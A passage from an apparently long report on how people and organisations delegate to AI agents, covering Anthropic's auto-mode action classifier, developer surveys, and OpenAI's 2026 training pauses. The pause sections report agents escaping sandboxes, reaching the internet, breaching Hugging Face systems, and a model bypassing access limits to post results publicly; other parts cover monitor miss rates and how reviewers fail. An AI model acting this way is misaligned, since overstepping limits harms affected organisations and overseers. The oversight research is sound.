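1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do commands on the user's list, unless the rule is so broad that it would let almost anything through.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them.
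3. Everything else, including most commands, goes to the second model. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass decides whether to block it.

The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence it. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The check would block this because the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent then gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

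In early tests on 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

If one action in a thousand were dangerous, 10,000 actions would produce about 40 false blocks and eight correct ones. A human operator might start ignoring alarms that were wrong this often, but in auto mode the agent handles most of them, and after a false one it usually only has to make another attempt.

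In the test with 1,053 people, the check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the check allowed. With reviewers this inattentive, adding a prompt that also required their approval would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it has a commercial interest in people leaving its agents to work longer. The most important omission is the number of harmless commands the check blocked in the same test, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from the earlier test is reassuring, but that test used an earlier version and the company's own staff.

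Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, a model graded the harm, and the rates in flagged sessions don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, found some weaknesses in the check by testing it with synthetic attacks. The share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes in response. Other researchers have begun to compare auto mode with rival approaches, but *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested auto mode with a different company's model, so its results won't translate directly to the product people use.

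Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that it could be worse than manual approval for people who read every prompt. The 1,053-person test suggests that few people do, at least among paid testers.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. This meant more delegation for users who had been approving each action, but less for those who switched from bypassing every prompt, since an automated check would now block some of their agent's actions. Later usage figures will partly reflect the new default, just as earlier ones reflected the old default of asking every time.

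### The fallback to manual approval

If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user for approval. If there is nobody to ask, the process stops. These limits prevent an agent from repeatedly trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

This returns users to approving actions, but the agent still does the work. Unlike many of the 670G's forced exits, this switch depends on what the agent has tried to do, so users don't have to do a regular chore to stay in auto mode.

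False alarms alone should seldom trigger the fallback. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions to produce twenty, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because an agent that has been wrongly blocked may try something similar next. Still, Anthropic reports that only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, contained any block.

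The fallback's weakness is that it relies on the same human reviewers whose poor performance was an argument for the automated check. But a user who has just seen three blocks in a row knows something may be wrong and might read the next prompt properly. The 1,053-person test didn't cover this case, because its dangerous command appeared without warning in an otherwise ordinary session.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

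Developers who approve prompts without reading them may still review agents' code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

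The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes developers who often approved only one of the survey's seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Quick approval can also be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless.

Code may be easier to check than a permission prompt. A developer can compare the old and new versions, run the tests and come back to the changes later. To answer a prompt, the developer has to predict what an action will do, often while thinking about something else.

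Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve requests without close review more often. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in 48 of the 77 combinations of development activity and action type they examined.

The survey also asked developers how much autonomy they granted for 11 activities, on a scale from one (close supervision) to five (independent work). About 53% chose four or five for testing, and 34% did for planning. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Sauer and Chavaillaz's participants also tended to stay near a preferred level of automation.

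Developers may still take the task into account. The remaining 70% of the variation includes measurement error and any differences in how individual developers adjust to particular activities. One developer might trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while another might do the opposite, and these choices would largely cancel out in the averages. Wu and colleagues add that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, which makes it harder to vary autonomy between kinds of work.

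Developers who had heard about failures weren't more cautious about approvals either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. People who use agents heavily probably hear about more incidents, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. A failure in a developer's own project might prompt more caution than hearing about someone else's.

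### When developers take work back

Developers who use agents sometimes work without them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of respondents said they did so when working by hand would be faster or easier, 51% when they wanted to understand a problem or practise a skill, and 38% when correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task themselves. The last reason comes closest to a loss of trust, but it applies to particular tasks, and all the respondents were using agents when surveyed.

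When the agent does something wrong, most developers redirect it. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned stopping a risky command. The agent usually still has work to do after such a correction.

Some developers keep certain actions for themselves and leave the rest to the agent, like the Tesla drivers who changed lanes by hand. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. About 22% wanted a prompt each time rather than blanket permission. One interviewee preferred to delete files personally, even when the agent had a good reason to delete them.

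Unwanted changes give developers a reason to tighten these limits. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another gave an agent full permission, and it added extra files and altered the project's introduction. A third refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

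Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 15 software engineers for *From Preventive to Reactive* and found that some had started restricting agents' permissions on their own initiative to manage security risks. An agent that can no longer change files can still read the code and suggest changes, which puts it at about level 4. It has considerably less autonomy, but the work is still far from manual control. There are too few such accounts to show how common the practice is, or whether developers restore the permissions once an agent has behaved well for a while.

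In 25% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, the developer wrote all the code but still used the agent to explain code, help find errors or manage versions. These sessions were therefore not fully manual, whether the developer had taken back the writing of code or had never handed it over.

Some users of coding agents do therefore return to manual work, mostly for tasks they can do faster alone or want to learn from. A smaller group withholds risky actions from the agent or insists on seeing every request. The main shift, however, is towards full delegation, either openly, when people turn prompts off, or less visibly, when they approve requests they haven't read. It is uncertain how much larger this shift is than the return to manual work, because the surveys recruited current users and the logs come from people who kept using agents. Both would miss developers who gave up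 after a bad experience or whose employers banned the agent.

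## Companies that restricted AI agents after incidents

A developer can change an agent's permissions in seconds, but the developer's employer can overrule that choice. Similarly, the US Air Force had operational control of the Army's Patriot batteries and withdrew their authority to fire. OpenAI restricted its staff's use of AI agents at least three times in 2026. Each time, it stopped a whole category of work, then let work resume under tighter limits.

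None of these restrictions put people back in manual control. Much of the work was reinforcement learning, and no employee could make a model's enormous number of trial attempts by hand, so the only alternative to delegating the work was to stop it. Stopping is more drastic than switching a pump to manual, but it is also more expensive to keep up, so the company has a strong reason to resume the work.

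### The September 2026 pause

An OpenAI agent was practising web searches as part of its training. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. On 20 September, it reached the internet anyway and used a public chatbot.

OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the pause lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October.

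The wider pause was probably shorter. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the pause hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by other agents on government websites. If so, most of the affected work stopped for about six days. OpenAI attributed the pause to the search agent incident, but the timing suggests that this may not have been the only reason.

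OpenAI said in advance that before ending the pause it had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and then do more red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. The search agent was never meant to have live internet access, so for runs like that one the main change was in how well OpenAI enforced the rule.

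On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that when an alert suggested a serious security breach, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Either this alert did not count as serious enough for this rule, or staff took far longer than it allowed.

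OpenAI has since made stopping faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. It acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into their own program. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, so if most of the two and a half hours went on making that decision, the new system would have saved little time.

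OpenAI already had a safety case for the training, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptable. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which was wrong, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, which it did. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any reinforcement learning run on the company's most advanced models continues. It also acknowledged that OpenAI's safety cases were far less rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power.

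### More access at each stage

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how a model gains access as it moves from training to release. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards comes before each move. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, the stages are:

| Stage | What the model can do | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Train and take tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
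| Internal deployment | Work for OpenAI's staff, with access to the internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), filters for dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Work for the public and for other organisations | Alignment, filters, and investigations of misuse afterwards |

Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's levels, these stages mainly limit what an agent can access, and do less to specify who approves its actions. An agent in training has restricted access but acts almost entirely on its own. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem, which is too many for any team of people to approve each action.

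An agent gains a great deal of access when a company starts using it internally, but it can also lose some independence. OpenAI, for example, generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on its automated reviewer, which refers potentially dangerous actions back to the user.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had already halted some of its work in July. During an internal test of cybersecurity skills, models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet gained access to it. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

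In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company describes what it stopped and how far it had restored each kind of work:

| What OpenAI stopped | Position on 18 August |
|---|---|
| Research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet | A limited, more secure way to run code came back "fairly quickly"; other work resumed case by case |
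| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold, while smaller runs tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Many research tasks involving Astra, its next major model, or cybersecurity | Still paused until they could move to more secure environments, with safety research first in line |

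OpenAI withdrew permission broadly and then restored it piece by piece. This order is sensible after a security breach, because at first a company can't tell which other runs share the weakness. Within weeks of the incident, OpenAI offered an intermediate setting, a limited way to run code, which differs from the popular claim that people take back all control and keep it.

Astra's capabilities were another reason for these restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the highest category in its safety rules, and confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. A model in that category can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun pausing some work because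 of Astra's capabilities, and that it denied its new measures were simply a reaction to the breach.

Operators in the simulated plants did the reverse, giving more work to a controller they thought competent. A pump becomes safer to leave alone as it improves, but a model that gets better at breaking into computers may become more useful and also more dangerous to leave alone. Its owner can therefore have good reason to restrict it before it has failed at anything.

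OpenAI increased monitoring as a condition of resuming. It had previously monitored its riskiest work but not every run that used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability used tools. It estimated that this took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. At that rate, a company that spends $10 million on running its agents would spend roughly another $2 million on monitoring them. This continuing cost could tempt it to cut back on monitoring after a few months without incidents.

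The tighter rules did not prevent the September incident. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the upgrades made after July as insufficient. This is some evidence that OpenAI restored its agents' authority too early, though the monitoring caught the second escape quickly. In July, by contrast, the company did not treat the matter as a security incident until an internal service had become unstable and stopped.

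### A model that worked for days

The earliest of the three restrictions involved agents that OpenAI's staff used for their own work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave some employees access and monitored their use of it.

This model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, but it got past the limits on its access and posted them on a public website, following the benchmark's general rules. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI then paused internal access to the model. OpenAI does not say how long the pause lasted, but limited access had been back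 for several weeks by 20 July.

The company changed the model and its supervision before restoring access. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and turned the failures into new tests. A monitor now checks the whole session, because a series of steps that are each harmless can add up to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can review what happened and let the agent continue if it was a false alarm.

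Pausing one session is a much smaller step than withdrawing the model from everyone. It also gives the user a specific reason to look, unlike a routine permission prompt. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt less often. If it interrupts too much, employees may start dismissing its alarms without checking them, as many users of coding agents do with ordinary prompts.

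OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The test is limited because the model might not repeat its earlier behaviour when it does a task again, and because OpenAI evaluated its own safeguards.

The new monitor also covered only part of the problem. OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access, but by then models in a different part of the company had already broken into Hugging Face's systems. Restricting only one AI model can be too narrow because another model from the same company may have learned similar behavior, whereas a pump failure in one part of a plant is usually no reason to distrust an unconnected controller elsewhere.

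### Restrictions that nobody announces

Most of the evidence about these cases comes from OpenAI, which wants to appear careful but also to get on with its research. Outsiders have checked only some of it. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reported in October that the two groups had not verified this. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

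Incidents don't always lead to a public pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that every major AI lab had recently disclosed cyber incidents. Anthropic had found evidence that its models breached real systems during evaluations, but it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The two companies may have faced different risks or judged similar risks differently. Anthropic could also have restricted some of its agents without announcing it.

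OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, many times the number of pauses it has announced. The comparison is rough, because one incident can affect several organisations and the company was looking back through old records. Still, the difference suggests that a company can learn of many failures without withdrawing its agents each time.

The three cases show that organisations sometimes restore an agent's authority after a serious failure, but not how often. A company that pauses something as conspicuous as the training of its best models has to explain itself, and has every reason to announce that work has resumed. Public cases probably make restoration look more common than it is, because a firm that bans a coding agent after a bad week and never reconsiders has no reason to tell anyone. Small restrictions, such as a manager removing an agent's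 access to one database, are also unlikely to make the news.

AI developers are also unusual because their business depends on running these models. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and Condon reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge. It can treat a pause as temporary because it does not intend to give up the models. An accounting firm whose agent makes an expensive mistake can return the work to its accountants, and if they cope well enough, the firm may never check whether the agent has improved.

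## Why partial delegation gives way

An accounting firm that takes work back from an AI agent may have noticed that checking the agent takes more effort than doing the work. The same comparison explains much of what pump users, missile crews and developers did. It is harder to explain why some people gave up help that was worth having and others stopped checking machines that still needed checking.

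### A cost model

Suppose the firm has a routine task that takes an accountant 10 minutes by hand. An agent can do it almost for free, but a mistake that nobody catches costs the firm 200 minutes of work later. An accountant who checks the agent's work spends 4 minutes on it, catches 80% of the mistakes and needs 10 minutes to repair each one. The figures are only an illustration. In symbols, the average cost of a task is:

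- *m* for manual work
- *pL* for full delegation, where *p* is the chance that the agent fails and *L* is the loss from a failure
- *s + p(1 − d)L + pdr* for supervision, where *s* is the cost of checking, *d* is the share of failures the check catches, and *r* is the cost of repairing one

With the firm's figures, supervision takes 4 + 48*p* minutes. The table compares this with the alternatives and with a slower, 8-minute check.

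| Chance of failure | Manual work | Full delegation | Supervision, 4-minute check | Supervision, 8-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| 15% | 10 | 30 | 11.2 | 15.2 |

With the 4-minute check, supervision is the cheapest option when the agent fails between about 2.6% and 12.5% of the time. Full delegation is cheaper if the agent fails less often than that, and manual work is cheaper if it fails more often. If the agent gradually got worse, the firm would move from full delegation to supervision, and only later to manual work.

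With the 8-minute check, supervision is never the cheapest option. Full delegation is best up to a failure rate of 5%, and manual work is best above it. If the failure rate rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, the firm would have good reason to switch from full delegation to manual work, although an observer might well call this an overreaction.

Poor detection has the same effect as slow checking. Supervision is worthwhile at some failure rate only if *s* is less than *dm*(1 − *r/L*). (Manual work and full delegation are equally good when *p* is *m/L*, and if supervision isn't better at that point, it isn't better at any other.) The firm's 4-minute check therefore has to catch more than 42% of mistakes. A Patriot crew had almost nothing to compare the computer's classification with, so its *d* was close to zero and even a very quick approval step was worth little. The paid testers in Anthropic's study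 refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the firm's check would have to take less than 1.3 minutes. A glance at a prompt is much quicker than that, so it may still be worthwhile, but the result is close to full delegation.

Higher stakes can also cause a jump from full delegation to manual work. If the agent fails 2% of the time, full delegation takes the least time on average when each failure loses 200 minutes, but manual work takes the least when each failure loses 2,000.

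How large the loss seems also depends on who bears it. Suppose a developer does the checking but bears only a tenth of the loss, or 20 minutes. Full delegation then takes the least of the developer's time until the failure rate reaches 50%, while an employer who bears the whole loss would want supervision once the rate reaches 2.6%. A safety department that answers for failures but doesn't do the manual work would be tempted to ban the agent. This may partly explain why developers drifted towards full delegation while the US Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire.

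### An autopilot that nobody used as intended

The firm in the example picks one arrangement and keeps it, but people who switch between arrangements also have to spend time on each change. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) examines an experiment in which this time seems to have mattered a lot.

Participants flew a simulated scout helicopter and typed commands to four other helicopters. The scout's autopilot could reach only 75% of the top manual speed and used more fuel, but it kept the scout moving while the pilot typed. The designers expected people working alone to turn it on before typing and off afterwards, but none of the five did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, one flew by hand almost all the time, and two used both but were no more likely to use the autopilot when typing.

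Setting up the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most bouts of typing lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the typing was also urgent, and if it was delayed, the pilot could lose one of the other helicopters for the rest of the session.

Kirlik worked out the best policy with a Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when circumstances change at random. The pilot earned one point per second with the autopilot on, and *M* points per second when flying by hand, but nothing for manual flying while typing. The pilot also lost *P* points for each second the typing was delayed. Typing took 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between bouts, so a pilot flying by hand earned points for only four-fifths of the time. Flying by hand throughout therefore beats using the autopilot throughout only if *M* is above 1.25.

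Suppose *M* is 1.4 and the typing can wait. If the autopilot takes one second to set up, the best policy is to switch back and forth as the designers intended, which earns 1.3 points per second. If it takes more than seven seconds, the best policy is to fly by hand throughout, which earns 1.1. When delays carry a high penalty (*P* = 5), switching is best only if set-up takes a second or less. If set-up takes longer, it is best to stay in one mode, and a small difference in flying skill can decide which one.

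Kirlik concluded that many of the participants may have been right not to use the autopilot as its designers intended. But there were only five participants, and Kirlik built the model after seeing their behavior and couldn't measure precisely how harmful a delay was. The analysis is best read as evidence that adjustable automation can end up at either extreme even when it hasn't failed and its users don't distrust it. Kirlik also cites a 1985 flight simulation by Berg and Sheridan, whose participants were reluctant to use an autopilot because it wasn't worth the effort of engaging it.

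The effort of switching back also helps to explain why drivers returned to automation more readily than users of Medtronic's 670G pump.

### Getting stuck in manual

A firm rarely knows an agent's failure rate and has to learn it from experience, but it stops learning when it stops using the agent. Suppose the accounting firm tries the agent on ten tasks with no idea how reliable it is. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from zero to 100% as equally likely, is a common way to represent this ignorance. With this prior, the estimated failure rate after *k* failures in *n* tasks is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

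One failure in ten tasks gives an estimated failure rate of 2/12, or 16.7%. This is above the 12.5% limit for supervision, so the firm goes back to manual work. It then gets no more evidence about the agent, so its estimate stays at 16.7% even if the agent was always better than that or has improved since.

If the true failure rate is 5%, supervision would save the firm 3.6 minutes per task. But the chance of at least one failure in ten tasks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so roughly four in ten firms would abandon a useful agent after the trial. Five more tasks without a failure would have lowered the estimate to 2/17, or 11.8%, and made supervision worthwhile again. A firm that was lucky in its trial keeps using the agent, so it will find out if its estimate is too low.

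This is an example of the hot stove effect, named after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones as well. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) found that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that look worse at first than they are, particularly risky and new ones. People or organisations can therefore seem averse to risk or resistant to change when they are not. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the theory to people who choose an option less often rather than abandoning it. An operator who occasionally uses a distrusted controller may therefore continue to underrate it, though presumably less than one who never uses it.

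Learning more slowly reduces the bias, but Denrell and March point out that a slow learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

The same kind of learning can push people towards full delegation. If the firm had seen no failures in 37 tasks, it would estimate a failure rate of 1/39, or just under 2.6%, and stop checking. Poor checks make this more likely. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 15% chance of getting through 37 tasks without a mistake. But if the checker catches just 13.6% of the mistakes, the firm has a 78% chance of seeing none.

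Few people are as isolated as this imaginary firm, because they hear from colleagues, read about new versions and sometimes have to use the machine anyway. OpenAI kept testing its models while it restricted their access, so it had new evidence for restoring it. The closest real case is probably a control loop in a process plant that one shift switched to manual and that nobody has a reason to try in automatic again, though it is unclear how many loops have got stuck like this.

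### Trust after a failure

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three groups: people who don't realise they have a choice, people who misjudge the value of automation, and people who knowingly choose the worse option. The firm that got stuck had misjudged the agent. A common explanation for such misjudgements is that people overreact when a machine fails.

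*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured how people's trust in software changed after each correct or wrong suggestion. On each of 40 trials, 75 people said which of two pictures they had seen before. Software then suggested an answer, and they could change theirs. The software was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After learning whether their final answer was correct, participants rated their trust in the software from 0 to 100. A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

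A perfectly rational learner would also react more strongly to failures, so this asymmetry need not be a bias. When a machine usually works, a failure is more informative than a success. After nine successes in a row, the accounting firm's estimate of the failure rate would be 9.1%. A tenth success would lower it by 0.8 percentage points, and a failure would raise it by 7.6.

The failures did not destroy trust either. At the end of the trials, trust averaged 57 in the group whose software was right 70% of the time, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group, so people seem to have tracked reliability reasonably well.

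Their response to harm was less rational. Trust in the software fell by 5.0 points when a wrong suggestion led someone to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when the person kept the correct answer, even though the software had made the same kind of mistake. This could help sustain supervision, since people lose less trust in a machine when they catch its mistakes than when they suffer from them.

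The participants had no way to turn the software off, so they couldn't get stuck without it. The experiment also measured trust rather than use. Patton's dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, reviews evidence that trust and use are too weakly related for one to serve as a measure of the other.

### Algorithm aversion

Research on algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms that perform better than people, gives stronger support to the idea that people are unforgiving. The best-known study is by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* reports that people in that study became more averse to a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even if it had done much better than the human forecaster. Dietvorst and his colleagues attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than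 in a person who makes the same mistake.

Other experiments have not found this. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2022), young adults chose whether to tie their pay to a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns, showed no strong preference between the two, and lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager after a mistake. In the lottery experiments in *Trust in Interactions with AI Systems* (Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer), most people delegated from the start to an algorithm that maximised expected winnings, and people mostly kept to their choice in later rounds. Those who won nothing were more likely to stop delegating only if the algorithm tried to infer their preferences.

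Reviews of this research suggest that aversion to AI is modest and depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found an average aversion of around a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that the resistance is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. A review of more than 160 studies supported this, according to MIT Sloan.

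Many of these studies ask people to choose between a machine and another person. With adjustable autonomy, people usually choose between the machine and doing the job themselves, and they may be less willing to defer. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes experiments in which people relied more on advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when 403 participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experts often ignored the algorithm's advice, which fits John Lee's emphasis on self-confidence.

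The stakes of a decision and experience with an algorithm may also affect when people go back to manual control and whether they stay there. In an experiment by Spiwoks and others, algorithm aversion became more common as the consequences of the decision became more serious. If the algorithm is better, serious consequences are a reason to use it more. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had people forecast share prices for 40 rounds with the help of an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. The participants' own intuition usually did considerably worse than the algorithm. They got feedback after each round, and their aversion fell with experience.

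### The price of control

Some people keep a decision even when they expect to do worse by keeping it. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their stated beliefs, they would have made the most money by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

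Overconfidence can't easily explain this, because the comparison already uses what participants believed about their own chances. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a similar premium with a different method. Participants set the minimum effort another person would have to put into a project before they would hand over control of it. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive. Later, participants put a cash value on the gambles that the two choices amounted to, with no mention of control. They valued the gambles that came with giving up control 16.7% more on average, so they had wanted extra compensation for handing it over. The premium also grew with the stakes.

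Both experiments involved handing control to a person, but *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) varied how much people gained or lost by ceding control to an algorithm. Telling people how well the algorithm performed made them more willing to pay for its help, though they still used it less than they should have.

A premium of this size would weaken the case for partial delegation but not remove it. Suppose the accountant values control at 1.5 minutes per task and feels that supervising the agent means losing control. Manual work then becomes preferable at a failure rate of 9.4% instead of 12.5%. If supervising still feels like being in control, the threshold stays at 12.5%. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) suggests that people can keep this feeling while working with an AI. In a game, 116 people found their AI partner more predictable, effective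 and enjoyable when they could adjust its behaviour than when its settings were hidden, all else being equal. A wish for control is therefore a better argument against full delegation than against sharing the work.

Public opinion has also moved a little towards keeping AI out. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after the boom that asked about AI's role in decisions such as granting a bank loan. The share of answers that gave AI no part in the decision rose from 18% to 26%. The share that favoured partial delegation, with some mixture of human and AI, fell from 72% to 67% but remained by far the largest. The decisions were hypothetical, and people who use a system every day may feel differently.

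### Blame

People may also keep doing work themselves because they will have to answer for it. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and didn't want AI in their work over the next one to three years. Three language models sorted 1,535 written answers into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the models' classifications.

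The median answer was that AI could produce the work but needed the developer's approval before it took effect. About three-quarters of answers gave AI no more autonomy than this. Only 10% let AI go ahead unless the developer objected, while 16% let it act alone. Developers who gave up approval therefore more often gave up the veto than kept it, perhaps because a veto is useful only to someone who keeps watching.

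Accountability had a limited effect. When a developer's sense of responsibility for a task was one standard deviation higher, the odds of letting AI produce the work were 18% lower. That would reduce a 50% chance to about 45%. One developer said that "marking my approval puts my name on it". But accountability didn't significantly predict whether developers would give up approval once AI was producing the work, or the overall level of autonomy they accepted.

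A one-standard-deviation increase in how much developers identified with a task lowered by 22% the odds that they would let AI decide, while a similar increase in how demanding the task was raised those odds by 20%. The kind of work made a larger difference. Compared with coding, developers accepted much less AI autonomy for mentoring, communication and design, and more for testing and code review.

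These are preferences, which may not match behavior, and Wu and colleagues note that most earlier research has the same limitation. A developer can want to approve everything and still stop reading the prompts within hours. All the respondents also worked for one company that encourages AI use, which may have made them more open to it than developers elsewhere.

Other research at Microsoft suggests that responsibility leads people to choose which parts of their work to delegate more than to refuse AI altogether. The title of *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) includes the remark that accountability "must not be delegated to non-human actors", but a person can delegate work and remain accountable for it. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of 860 developers, found that they consistently wanted AI to handle the overhead and leave them the craft.

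An organisation's need for somebody to blame may also help to preserve supervision in name after it has stopped in practice. The organisation has a reason to require a signature, but less reason to give the signer enough time or information to check anything. Hawley's "warm body" at the Patriot control station is an example. Such a supervisor has little effect on the outcome but still takes the blame, and might reasonably prefer to do the job by hand or have no part in it.

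### The cases compared

People usually went back to manual control after repeated trouble, as insulin pump users and plant operators did, and seldom because of one dramatic failure. Sudden withdrawals of authority came from organisations, after deaths or security breaches. Whether the machine regained its authority seems to have depended on someone having both a reason to try it again and a way to find out if it had improved. OpenAI had both, while the Air Force had less reason to loosen its rules for Patriot.

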